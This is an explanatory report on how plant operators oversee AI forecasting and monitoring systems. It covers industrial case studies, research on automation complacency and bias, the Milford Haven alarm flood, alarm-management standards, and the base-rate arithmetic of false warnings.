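# Human oversight of AI decision-support systems in industrial production

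## What do AI forecasting and monitoring systems do in a plant, and who oversees them?

Factories, refineries and steelworks use artificial intelligence largely to predict things such as how much of a product customers will order, how much electricity tomorrow's production will use, or whether a pump is wearing out. In most cases, a person reads the prediction and decides whether to change the production schedule, slow a machine or do nothing. Software that gives people predictions, warnings or recommendations but leaves the decision to them is called a decision-support system. The two most important types in production are forecasting models, which predict future quantities such as demand, output or energy use, and monitoring models, which use sensor data or images to flag faults, defects or abnormal conditions.

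Human oversight means the arrangements by which people watch an AI system, judge its output and can correct or stop it. The operator is the person in the plant who receives the output and can act on it, whether in a control room, in a maintenance office or beside an assembly line. How much an operator can do depends a good deal on where the AI system sits among the plant's older layers of control, because those layers determine how much time the operator has to react and what happens if nobody does.

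### How a plant is run

The basic unit of control is the loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in a 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the pressure in a vessel, and sends the value to a controller. The controller calculates a correction from that value and a set point, the value the process should hold, and sends a command to an actuator, typically a valve or a motor. The process changes, and the sensor measures again. Loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, and no person takes part in any single cycle. In a refinery or chemical works, a distributed control system coordinates the loops through a supervisory computer that sends set points to local controllers around the site.

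At the next level up, operators in the control room follow the process on screens, adjust set points and can take over by hand. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, alarms alert operators to deviations and abnormal events that need timely action or assessment. An alarm doesn't change the process itself, so it works only if somebody responds.

A protection system backs up the alarms and acts without any human response. A trip detects that the process has crossed a limit and brings the equipment to a safe state, for instance by cutting the power or isolating part of the plant. An interlock blocks commands that could create a hazard, whether they come from an operator or the control system. HSE expects this protection to be sufficiently independent of ordinary control, so that one fault cannot disable both. Many plants therefore give the safety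 system its own sensors, logic and actuators.

Plants commonly set an alarm some way below the trip point so that the operator can correct the problem and keep producing. If that fails, the trip shuts the equipment down. According to HSE, designers typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may claim one in a hundred. These are planning assumptions rather than measurements, but they show how little safety engineers rely on a person reacting correctly. At some sites, the safety function is the operator's response to an alarm rather than an automatic action. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets stricter requirements for those alarms than for general ones, including more documentation, training and testing.

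AI is used at nearly every level of this structure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies, gives examples for each level. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies. At the supervisory level, models monitor equipment for early signs of trouble and alert the operator. At the site level, models use stored sensor data to predict maintenance needs or recommend actions. Language models typically run at a higher level, in the business networks.

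A prediction from such a model usually reaches the operator before any alarm, just as the alarm comes before the trip. It is less certain than an alarm, which goes off when a measurement crosses a set limit. The predicted event may never happen, so the operator has to decide whether the prediction deserves a response.

### Four kinds of system in use

Forecasts of demand and energy leave the most time for human review. C3 AI's *Steel Company Transforms Value Chain with AI* (2025), a supplier's account of its work for an unnamed national steelmaker, describes software that forecasts demand, plans raw material stocks and schedules the casting machines. The supplier reports forecast accuracy above 92% and a 98% cut in production planning and scheduling time. If the second figure is accurate, the planner's job has changed from building a schedule to checking one.

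Energy forecasts work in a similar way. At another steel company, C3 AI used planned production schedules, sensor data and electricity tariffs to forecast the energy use of a hot rolling mill. Before that, the company had often halted production abruptly to limit its demand charges, the part of an electricity bill that depends on peak power draw. A planner who knows a peak is coming can move a batch instead. *A Novel Approach to Energy Management in Electric Steelworks* (Colla, Dettori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype trained on data from one real steelworks. Neural networks estimate each furnace batch's energy use, average power and duration from inputs such as the steel grade and the weight of scrap. An optimisation program then looks for a schedule that moves energy-intensive batches to cheaper hours. The planner can change the order until the batch starts, which often leaves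 hours to decide, and a wrong forecast mostly costs money.

Models that predict equipment failure work over days or weeks. Viking Analytics, a Swedish company, has brought to market a vibration-monitoring tool that came out of EXPLAIN, a European research project that ended in May 2025. According to *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, the ITEA programme's summary of the project, the tool helps users understand how their machines are behaving and which ones need attention first. The maintenance planner can then inspect a machine, order a part, bring a planned stop forward or wait. Waiting risks a breakdown, while acting risks replacing equipment too early, which is the risk CISA names in a fictional assessment of a model that would give 30 days' notice of generator failures.

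TotalEnergies runs a delayed coker at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The unit heats heavy oil until it cracks into lighter products. Coke builds up inside the heater tubes, and operators have to remove it periodically. Since July 2025, a model has predicted this build-up, with an update every two hours over a cycle of 28 to 30 days, and given guidance on when to clean. In Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), Thomas Klein, the site's process control engineer, puts the model's accuracy at about 75%. That is accurate enough to help operators plan, but too low for them to follow the guidance without checking it.

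In visual quality inspection, a camera photographs each product and a monitoring model sorts the images into good and defective. Prodrive, a Dutch manufacturer that took part in EXPLAIN, internally uses a tool that lets staff without machine-learning expertise set up these inspections. The person who sets up an inspection can take as long as the task needs. Another person typically stands at the line, sees the image of each flagged part and decides whether to pass it, scrap it or send it for rework. On a moving line they may have only seconds to decide, unless flagged parts go to a separate bench. Usually nobody rechecks the parts the model passes, so a defect it misses goes unnoticed unless the plant also checks samples by hand.

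Control-room assistants give operators minutes to act on a warning. The Port Arthur coker depends on steady high-pressure steam, and a dip in pressure can trip a compressor, which may shut the plant down and send gas to the flare. An operator who acts early enough can keep the plant running by cutting the steam supply to less critical equipment. TotalEnergies has piloted an assistant from the control-system supplier Honeywell that predicts these disturbances. Honeywell (2025) reported that it forecast five events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Klein later said warnings came 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and counted at least two alerts on which operators had acted. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), which covers the product's commercial release after pilots at TotalEnergies and Chevron, gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes.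 None of the three accounts gives the number of false warnings or missed dips, so the lead time is better documented than the reliability. In the time available, the operator has to notice the alert, compare it with the pressure trend, choose which equipment can lose steam, and cut its supply.

TotalEnergies dropped one part of the pilot, a model that predicted when the coker's drums would fill. This model reached 75% accuracy, the same as the heater model, but the decision to switch drums depended on conditions it did not cover, so the prediction alone was not much help.

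For alarms at more than 300 measurement points on the coker, the same assistant can show an operator what happened in the past and which response worked best. Klein found this guidance most valuable for newer operators, since experienced ones can often anticipate an alarm from the state of the process. The product uses language models, according to Automation World, and these can produce plausible but false statements. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. At Port Arthur, the company's own experts validated and approved the alarm guidance. Their review is very important because an operator has little time during an alarm to check whether a recommended response is sound.

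### A compressor with a failing bearing

The following example, including the plant and every figure, is invented, and this report will use it again. A chemical plant has one large compressor that feeds gas to a reactor. Sensors on its bearings measure vibration and temperature, and a monitoring model reads them every minute. During a night shift a message appears on the operator's screen: one bearing will probably fail within eight hours, and the operator should reduce the compressor's load to 70%.

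Vibration is at 5 millimetres per second. The ordinary alarm sounds at 7 and the safety system trips the compressor at 11, so the machine looks healthy on every conventional instrument. Reducing the load would cut the night's output by nearly a third, but a failed bearing would stop the reactor for days. The operator can reduce the load as advised, reduce it by less, keep running or stop the compressor. The operator can also send a technician to check with a hand-held vibration meter. CISA recommends training staff to do this kind of check, validating AI output with other sensors and their own senses. The model is not connected to the compressor's controls, and the safety system will trip the compressor at 11 whatever the model predicts or the operator decides.

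Understanding, in this setting, means knowing what a prediction refers to, what evidence it rests on and how far to rely on it in present conditions, well enough to decide what to do. The operator needs to know which bearing the warning concerns, which readings have changed and how often such warnings have proved right, but does not need to follow the model's arithmetic. An override is a decision to reject or change the system's prediction or recommendation. Keeping the compressor at full load is an override, and so is reducing the load to 85%. Intervention is a broader term for any action by the operator that changes what the process or the AI system does, including overrides, shutdowns and reducing the load as advised.

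The operator on shift is only one of the people who oversee the model. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, separates control from oversight, which people often use interchangeably. An operator who adjusts the compressor is exercising control. Oversight means finding out whether the model still performs within acceptable limits, which takes weeks of records that a shift operator does not have. Models lose accuracy when production changes, so somebody, most naturally a process or maintenance engineer, has to compare past warnings with what technicians found when they opened the machine. Salgado-Criado also questions whether the overseer must be human, and would give the task to software wherever software is better at it in every relevant respect. Plants can already automate some of this oversight. CISA describes a statistical check that picks out abnormal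 values among a maintenance model's predictions.

### Advice, veto and watching

As described, the compressor model only gives advice. The load stays the same until the operator changes it, so the advice has no effect while the operator is busy elsewhere.

The plant could instead set the software to reduce the load after ten minutes unless the operator cancels. The operator can then veto the action, but doing nothing now allows the reduction instead of preventing it, so a wrong prediction takes effect whenever nobody has time to check it. Or the software might reduce the load at once and record the change on the screen, in which case the operator only watches and can at best deal with the consequences.

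The refinery and steelworks systems described above belong to the first arrangement, advice. CISA uses a simpler distinction, between passive systems and active ones that influence control directly. It urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it recommends limiting AI's active control of plant equipment without a human in the loop. Automatic action can still be appropriate, as with trips, which have always acted alone because people cannot reliably meet very short time limits. But a trip has one narrow task and a known safe state to reach, and engineers can test it against a fixed threshold, which makes it much more predictable than a model that has learned from past data.

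However, the way a plant has wired the system does not settle who is really deciding. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), argues that if a person accepts a decision-support system's output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. Its examples come from policing, medicine and welfare offices, but the reasoning applies easily to factories. If an operator reduces the compressor's load at every prompt without looking at the vibration trend, the model is in effect making the decision. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS says the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) should treat it as though it were acting autonomously and arrange oversight to match.

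## Do operators keep checking a system that is usually right?

Operators are more likely to stop checking a model's warnings gradually than by deliberate choice, over months in which the model keeps being right and their checks find no errors. Research on people who work with automation distinguishes two failures here.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. A complacent operator at the chemical plant would stop looking at the bearing readings between warnings, because the model has always caught problems in time. This may do no harm for years. Automation bias shows in the operator's decisions, as commission or omission errors. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice, such as cutting the load because the model warns about a bearing whose readings are flat. An omission error is missing a problem because the system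 did not flag it, such as doing nothing about a bearing's rising temperature because the model gave no warning.

Complacency is mainly a problem of attention. An operator with several things to watch spends less time on a display that almost never shows anything unexpected, and more on tasks that seem to need attention. The same neglect can lead to automation bias, when the operator accepts advice without opening the data that would contradict it. But an operator can also check all the data and still accept wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. It found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

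### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a good automatic system can make the operator's job harder. The paper is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment, and mainly concerns process plants. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. The operator therefore has to handle the rare, difficult cases without the practice that routine ones used to provide.

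Operators who only monitor a process gradually lose the skill of controlling it manually. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct, so the output swings around its target. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

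Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process has been doing lately. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in at once doesn't have that time and must decide with very little information.

Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively monitor a source where little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argues that operators face an "impossible task" if a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do. They cannot check those decisions one by one and can only judge whether they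 look acceptable.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is unrealistic. It also recommends automation that fails obviously, since a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. The plants whose automation works best may need to spend the most on training, because their operators rarely have to take manual control.

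Most of this concerns automation that runs the process itself. When a model only advises, the operator still controls the process, so the skill most at risk is probably diagnosis. Bainbridge expected operators who follow advice to react more slowly and with less coordination than operators who can work out the steps themselves. Operators who follow advice also get no practice in working out the steps.

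### Watching automation while doing other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers recorded how many of these the participants caught. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

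After about 20 minutes, participants using an automated routine with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than those using one with varying reliability. This suggests that people check a system less when it behaves predictably, and not only when it performs well.

When participants only had to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that people miss failures because other tasks compete for their attention, rather than because they are unable to see the problem. The result does not contradict Bainbridge on vigilance, since 30-minute sessions are too short to show what happens over a night shift. But control-room operators usually have other work, and the result implies that a plant cannot judge their checking by how well they do it when they have no other tasks.

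The pattern is less consistent outside the laboratory task. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but that the findings overall are mixed.

### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

More recently, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice in a setting much closer to a real control room. Forty-eight volunteers, most of them master's students in chemical engineering without experience as operators, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. The display had 80 alarms plus some irrelevant ones, a milder version of the alarm overload that real operators face. Twenty-three people worked with an alarm list, a production graph and on-screen procedures.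 The other 25 also had a box with AI recommendations.

The recommendations came from a dynamic influence diagram, a model that uses probabilities to connect the plant's measurements, the actions open to the operator and the cost of accidents such as a tank implosion. It checks for readings that don't fit together, such as a low nitrogen flow into a tank while automatic control is on, and searches for a fault that would explain them. It then projects the process ten minutes ahead, in one-minute steps, and picks the actions with the best expected outcome. A second model, trained by trial and error, narrows a recommended range to an exact setting, for instance 5.6 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour within a range of 4 to 7. If that setting falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range.

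Each participant faced three faults. In scenario 1, automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup, which took two minutes to start, and slow a pump in the meantime. In scenario 3, the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator repaired the fault on site.

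The table gives mean times in seconds for 21 people in each group. Reaction time ends at the participant's first step, such as switching a valve from automatic to manual, and response time ends at the corrective adjustment. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Scenario | Measure | Without AI advice | With AI advice | p-value |
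|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaction time | 276 | 107 | below 0.01 |
| 1 | Response time | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| 2 | Reaction time | 267 | 63 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Response time | 361 | 155 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | Reaction time | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
| 3 | Response time | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

The advice clearly led participants to take the first step sooner in scenarios 1 and 2, by roughly three minutes. It significantly sped up the adjustment only in scenario 2. These results go against Bainbridge's expectation that advice slows people down, but the participants were novices who could not easily have worked out the steps alone, so experienced operators might gain less. The times also varied a great deal. In scenario 1, the standard deviation of the aided group's reaction times was 131 seconds, more than the mean, so some participants must have reacted far later than the average.

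The aided group worked faster but may have understood the situation less well. During each scenario, the researchers asked participants questions to test their situation awareness, meaning their knowledge of the state of the process, what it means and what will happen next. The aided group scored significantly lower. After each scenario, participants rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, and the groups' ratings did not differ significantly. These results are compatible because people can understand less without knowing it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that the aided group relied too much on the AI. They think people who work through a written procedure take longer but understand the situation better. The researchers would reserve the AI's advice for when time is short.

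However, the same team has also reported the opposite. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found that the AI support increased situation awareness among 47 participants on the formaldehyde simulator. The effect on awareness is therefore unsettled and probably depends on how it is measured.

The evidence on workload is also weaker than the 2024 paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, the system can reduce cognitive workload, but the overall workload score, an average of six ratings, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.59). Of the six ratings, only frustration was significantly lower with the advice. In raw data from 31 people, heart rate was also lower, at the edge of significance.

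Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, returned to this question with data from 41 participants and corrected for each person's baseline. In this analysis, the difference in pulse was not significant. Pupils, which widen with mental effort, were 5% to 9% smaller in the aided group while a critical alarm was active, a significant difference. This suggests that the aided participants were making less effort, but it doesn't show whether the advice had spared them needless work or they were thinking less about the process.

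The experiment measures how quickly people act on advice that is right or soon corrected. It does not test whether they catch bad advice, because the researchers do not report planting any. In scenario 2, the system first identified the wrong fault, a failed control valve, but it re-evaluated after ten seconds and corrected itself. In scenario 3, its first remedy didn't work, and it then told the participant to call the supervisor. Participants didn't have to notice either error, because anyone who kept following the advice still ended up taking the right action.

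### When the advice is wrong

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, deliberately included a wrong diagnosis in a test of such aids. Their 56 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, a task meant to make the same mental demands as control-room work. When a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor failed, participants had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected system by hand during the minute the repair took. After a day's training, 14 participants worked without an aid and the other 42 each used one of three. The first aid gave only a diagnosis, the second also recommended actions, and the third also carried out those actions once the participant had confirmed them.

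The aids diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly. Aided participants got almost every diagnosis right, compared with 91% in the unaided group, and they were faster. The nineteenth diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 aided participants followed it. Thirteen of the 14 unaided participants diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. The researchers had told the aided participants beforehand that the system was not perfect and had warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

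Only seven of these 18 people skipped any of the readings they needed to see the contradiction. The other 11 opened all of them and still ordered the wrong repair. Readings appeared only when a participant clicked on them, so the researchers could also measure how long people spent on each. When the aid was wrong, participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

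Manzey and colleagues conclude from this and a second experiment that people can follow wrong advice because they check incompletely, see the contradiction but discount it, or look at the reading without taking it in. A plant that logs whether operators open the vibration trend before accepting a warning would detect only the incomplete checks. Such a log would not have flagged 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong advice in this experiment.

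In earlier experiments with essentially the same task, the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21% to 75%. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues likewise found that a failure affects people more strongly than a run of good performance. Letting operators experience failures in training therefore probably works better than telling them that the system is fallible. This does not quite contradict the 2010 review, since a measure can reduce automation bias without preventing it.

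Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. Correct advice from an aid improved their decisions considerably. With wrong advice they did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The pilots' experience did not protect them, but neither pilots nor students are plant operators, and people who know a process well might recognise a false diagnosis sooner.

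### More automation, harder recovery

In the life-support experiment, the share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three aids. But participants whose aid carried out the actions had more trouble afterwards, when they had to manage faults entirely by hand again. They kept the oxygen level in range slightly less well than before they had the aid, while the others had improved with practice.

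This fits the results of 18 experiments, run between 1990 and the early 2010s, that compared at least two degrees of automation, ranging from systems that only present information to systems that act. Together, they show that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the system works but worsens it when the system breaks down and people have to take over. The average rank correlation between degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to +1, was +0.51 in routine operation (16 experiments) and −0.34 after a breakdown (nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation, but less consistently. Five of 11 experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

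The trade-off was sharpest where the automation went from analysing information to recommending or carrying out an action, although only six of the experiments made that comparison. For the compressor, this suggests that the operator stays more involved if the warning says only that a bearing will probably fail within eight hours than if it adds "reduce the load to 70%". But the recommendation saves time, and the formaldehyde experiment shows that it can save inexperienced people a lot of time. A plant has to decide whether involvement or speed matters more for a given warning, and when it has eight hours to respond, it can probably do without the extra speed.

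Researchers disagree about how far such averages apply to a refinery. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The pooled figures are also based on rankings of which condition did better, so they show the direction of an effect but not how much performance a plant would lose. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can be used to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They consider the behaviour of these systems essentially unpredictable and would rather develop design principles inductively.

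### Is it rational to check less?

A more basic objection is that an operator who checks a reliable system less often may be using the time well. Manzey's results partly support this. A participant who accepted all 19 diagnoses without checking would have been right 18 times, or 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people working without help. Checking also takes effort that other tasks may need. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

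In simple terms, a check is worth making if the probability that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the loss from following it, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose one compressor warning in 20 is false. Reducing the load to 70% for a 12-hour night loses 3.6 hours of full production, so following every warning without checking wastes an average of about 11 minutes of production per warning. Sending a technician with a vibration meter is worthwhile if it costs less than that lost production and reliably exposes false warnings. If only one warning in 200 is false, the average waste falls to about a minute, and sending a technician every time is hard to justify.

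Checking less is therefore complacent only when operators check less than they should. Manzey and colleagues set that standard by working out in advance which readings each diagnosis required. Their participants were fairly conscientious by this measure. While the aid was reliable, they opened about 94% of the necessary readings, and over time they saved effort only by dropping readings that were useful but not essential, which looks sensible.

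It does not explain why 11 people followed the wrong diagnosis even though they had opened everything they needed to check it.

The calculation also depends on an error rate that an operator on shift rarely knows. Someone who stops checking will discover fewer of the model's mistakes, so the model will seem more reliable than it is, even if changes in production are making it worse. The loss also depends on the type of error. A false warning loses the plant part of a night's output, but a failing bearing that the model does not flag can stop the reactor for days. It can therefore be worth checking the bearing readings now and then when there is no warning, even though the bearings are nearly always fine at those times. To decide how often to check, the plant needs to know how many past warnings were false and how many failures came without a warning.

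## What happens when operators receive too many alarms?

In an alarm flood, warnings arrive faster than anyone can read them, so even a careful operator can miss the one that matters. Alarm fatigue develops more slowly, as operators who have seen many alarms that were false or needed no action start to respond later or less often. A monitoring model can make both problems worse because it adds warnings that somebody has to judge.

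### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a morning thunderstorm started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and upset several process units. Staff shut most of them down but kept the catalytic cracker running. This unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products, which a series of columns then separates. An explosion followed about five hours later.

HSE's investigators traced the explosion to the outlet valve of one column, the debutaniser. The valve had closed when the storm interrupted the flow and should have reopened when the flow returned, but it stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column and could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, where the refinery burned off surplus gas. The liquid filled a drum meant to catch it before it reached the flame. An earlier modification had reduced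 the drum's capacity to empty itself, and nobody had assessed the consequences. Liquid then overflowed into the drum's corroded outlet pipe, which broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and ignited some 110 metres away. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, and caused about £48 million of damage.

In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. The priority labels were little help because about 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms were ranked as high priority. The screens also gave them no overview of the process. A display comparing the flow into the debutaniser with the flow out could have shown that the valve was closed, regardless of its indicator.

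The alarm flood is the best-known part of the accident, but HSE's short case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists it as one of several failures. The others include poor maintenance, the unassessed modification, the missing overviews and the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The 275 alarms came at the end of a five-hour upset, and for much of that time the lack of an overview probably mattered at least as much as the number of alarms.

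HSE recommended that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and make safety-critical ones easy to distinguish from the rest. The ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on somebody responding to a control-system alarm. HSE also wanted screens that give an overview of the process, operators who can check for themselves whether flows in and out balance, and clear guidance on when to shut a unit down.

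### How many alarms can one operator handle?

Three documents now guide alarm design in the process industries. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, first published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999 with input from HSE. The fourth and current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The American standard, ISA-18.2, dates from 2009. Its current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), which ISA has begun to revise. The international standard, IEC 62682, was developed from the American one, and its current edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

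*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' (IChemE) Safety Centre, brings together the main limits on alarms for each operator console in a large plant with a central control room.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
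| Share of time in an alarm flood | below 1% | above 2.5% |
| Alarms left standing for a long period, such as 24 hours | fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

The figures come from the 2016 ISA standard and the third edition of EEMUA's guide. Both EEMUA and IEC have published new editions since, so a plant should check the values against those editions before adopting them.

The average of one alarm in ten minutes is based on the expectation that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at 25 times the rate at which a flood begins. The guidance also suggests that about 5% of alarms should have high priority, compared with 87% at Milford Haven.

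An average alarm rate can hide a flood of alarms, as the trade magazine Chemical Engineering points out. A 12-hour shift with 72 alarms meets the target of six an hour, even if 60 of them arrive in the same ten minutes. The magazine also uses a looser target of 12 an hour, which the IChemE Safety Centre classes as sub-optimal.

A model's warnings may not count towards these limits, because EEMUA treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. A warning that a compressor bearing will fail within eight hours may belong on a list of alerts, where it won't compete with an alarm that needs a response within two minutes. But the operator still has to read it. A plant that moves the model's output to a separate screen and measures only alarms will record a good alarm rate while the operator's workload grows.

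### Why most warnings from a good model can be false

Suppose the compressor's monitoring model makes one prediction for each eight-hour shift, and a bearing fault follows in one shift out of 1,000. The model catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of normal shifts. Over 1,000 shifts, nearly a year of round-the-clock production, it gives the following warnings:

- real: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false: 999 × 0.05 = 49.95

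The operator therefore receives about 51 warnings, of which about one is real. The probability that a given warning is real is 0.95 / 50.9, or 1.9%. This happens even though the model is working properly, because normal shifts are so much more common than faults that even a small error rate on them produces far more false warnings than there are faults. The share of cases in which the event occurs, here one in 1,000, is called the base rate.

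Overall accuracy does not show this problem. The model is right in 95% of shifts, but software that never gave a warning would be useless and still be right in 99.9% of them.

The last section assumed that one compressor warning in 20 was false. Because faults are so rare, the model would have to flag only about one normal shift in 20,000 to achieve that. At the error rates used here, an operator who followed every warning might lose more production to false warnings than to the failure itself. If each false warning led the operator to cut the load for a 12-hour night, and 3.6 hours of production were lost each time, 50 false warnings would add up to 180 lost hours, or seven and a half days.

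Checking a warning with a separate instrument considerably changes the probability that the fault is real. Suppose a technician's hand-held meter also catches 95% of faults and wrongly indicates a fault in 5% of healthy bearings, and that its errors are independent of the model's. If the meter confirms the warning, the probability of a real fault rises from 1.9% to about 27%. The vibration trend on the operator's screen adds less, because the model has already used the same readings.

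The plant can also change the threshold, the risk score at which the model gives a warning. A higher threshold means fewer false warnings but more missed faults. The next table assumes that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for normal shifts and one for shifts before a fault, positioned to match the error rates above.

| Normal shifts flagged | Faults missed | False warnings per 1,000 shifts | Warnings that are real |
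|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 50 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 10 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 42% | 1 | 37% |

Most warnings are false even at the highest threshold, where the model misses two faults in five. Only a better model or additional evidence can reduce both false warnings and missed faults at once.

The best threshold depends on how people respond to a warning. Moving from the 5% row to the 1% row removes 40 false warnings per 1,000 shifts, but the model misses about 12 more faults in every 100. If a missed fault stops production for three days, the extra misses lose an average of 8.5 hours of production per 1,000 shifts, or about 13 minutes for each false warning avoided. The lower threshold (the 5% row) is better if a false warning loses less production than that, because a technician can check the bearing while the compressor runs, but the higher threshold is better if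 the operator responds by cutting the load all night.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

Experiments suggest that operators do not treat the fiftieth warning like the first, although that calculation assumes they do. The experiments distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alert when it comes, from reliance, which means not checking the data when there is no alert.

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments in which 56 people flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an imperfect aid. With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, which suggests that participants took the alerts less seriously. Misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks, probably because participants no longer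 trusted the aid to alert them and spent more time watching the gauges themselves.

A year later, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found the two habits harder to separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), 32 students did a tracking task while an aid helped them monitor a system. An aid prone to false alarms harmed overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms affected both compliance and reliance, whereas misses appeared to affect only reliance. This is a reason to set the alarm threshold somewhat higher than the production figures alone would suggest, but misses still matter because a laboratory score does not reflect the cost of a failed bearing.

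People are much less likely to ignore unreliable alarms when they can check them. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested 256 people in four experiments. When participants couldn't check the alarms and no more than half were genuine, most participants left many unanswered. This happened much less when they could see the underlying data, even if looking at it took effort, although workload influenced the result. Only 1.9% of the compressor model's warnings are genuine, so dismissing them would be correct 98% of the time. An operator who can't check them will probably learn to dismiss them.

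Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared earlier experiments to try to estimate how reliable a diagnostic aid has to be to help at all. They found that performance rose with the aid's reliability, and that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. They also noted that people may keep depending on such an aid when they would do better to ignore it.

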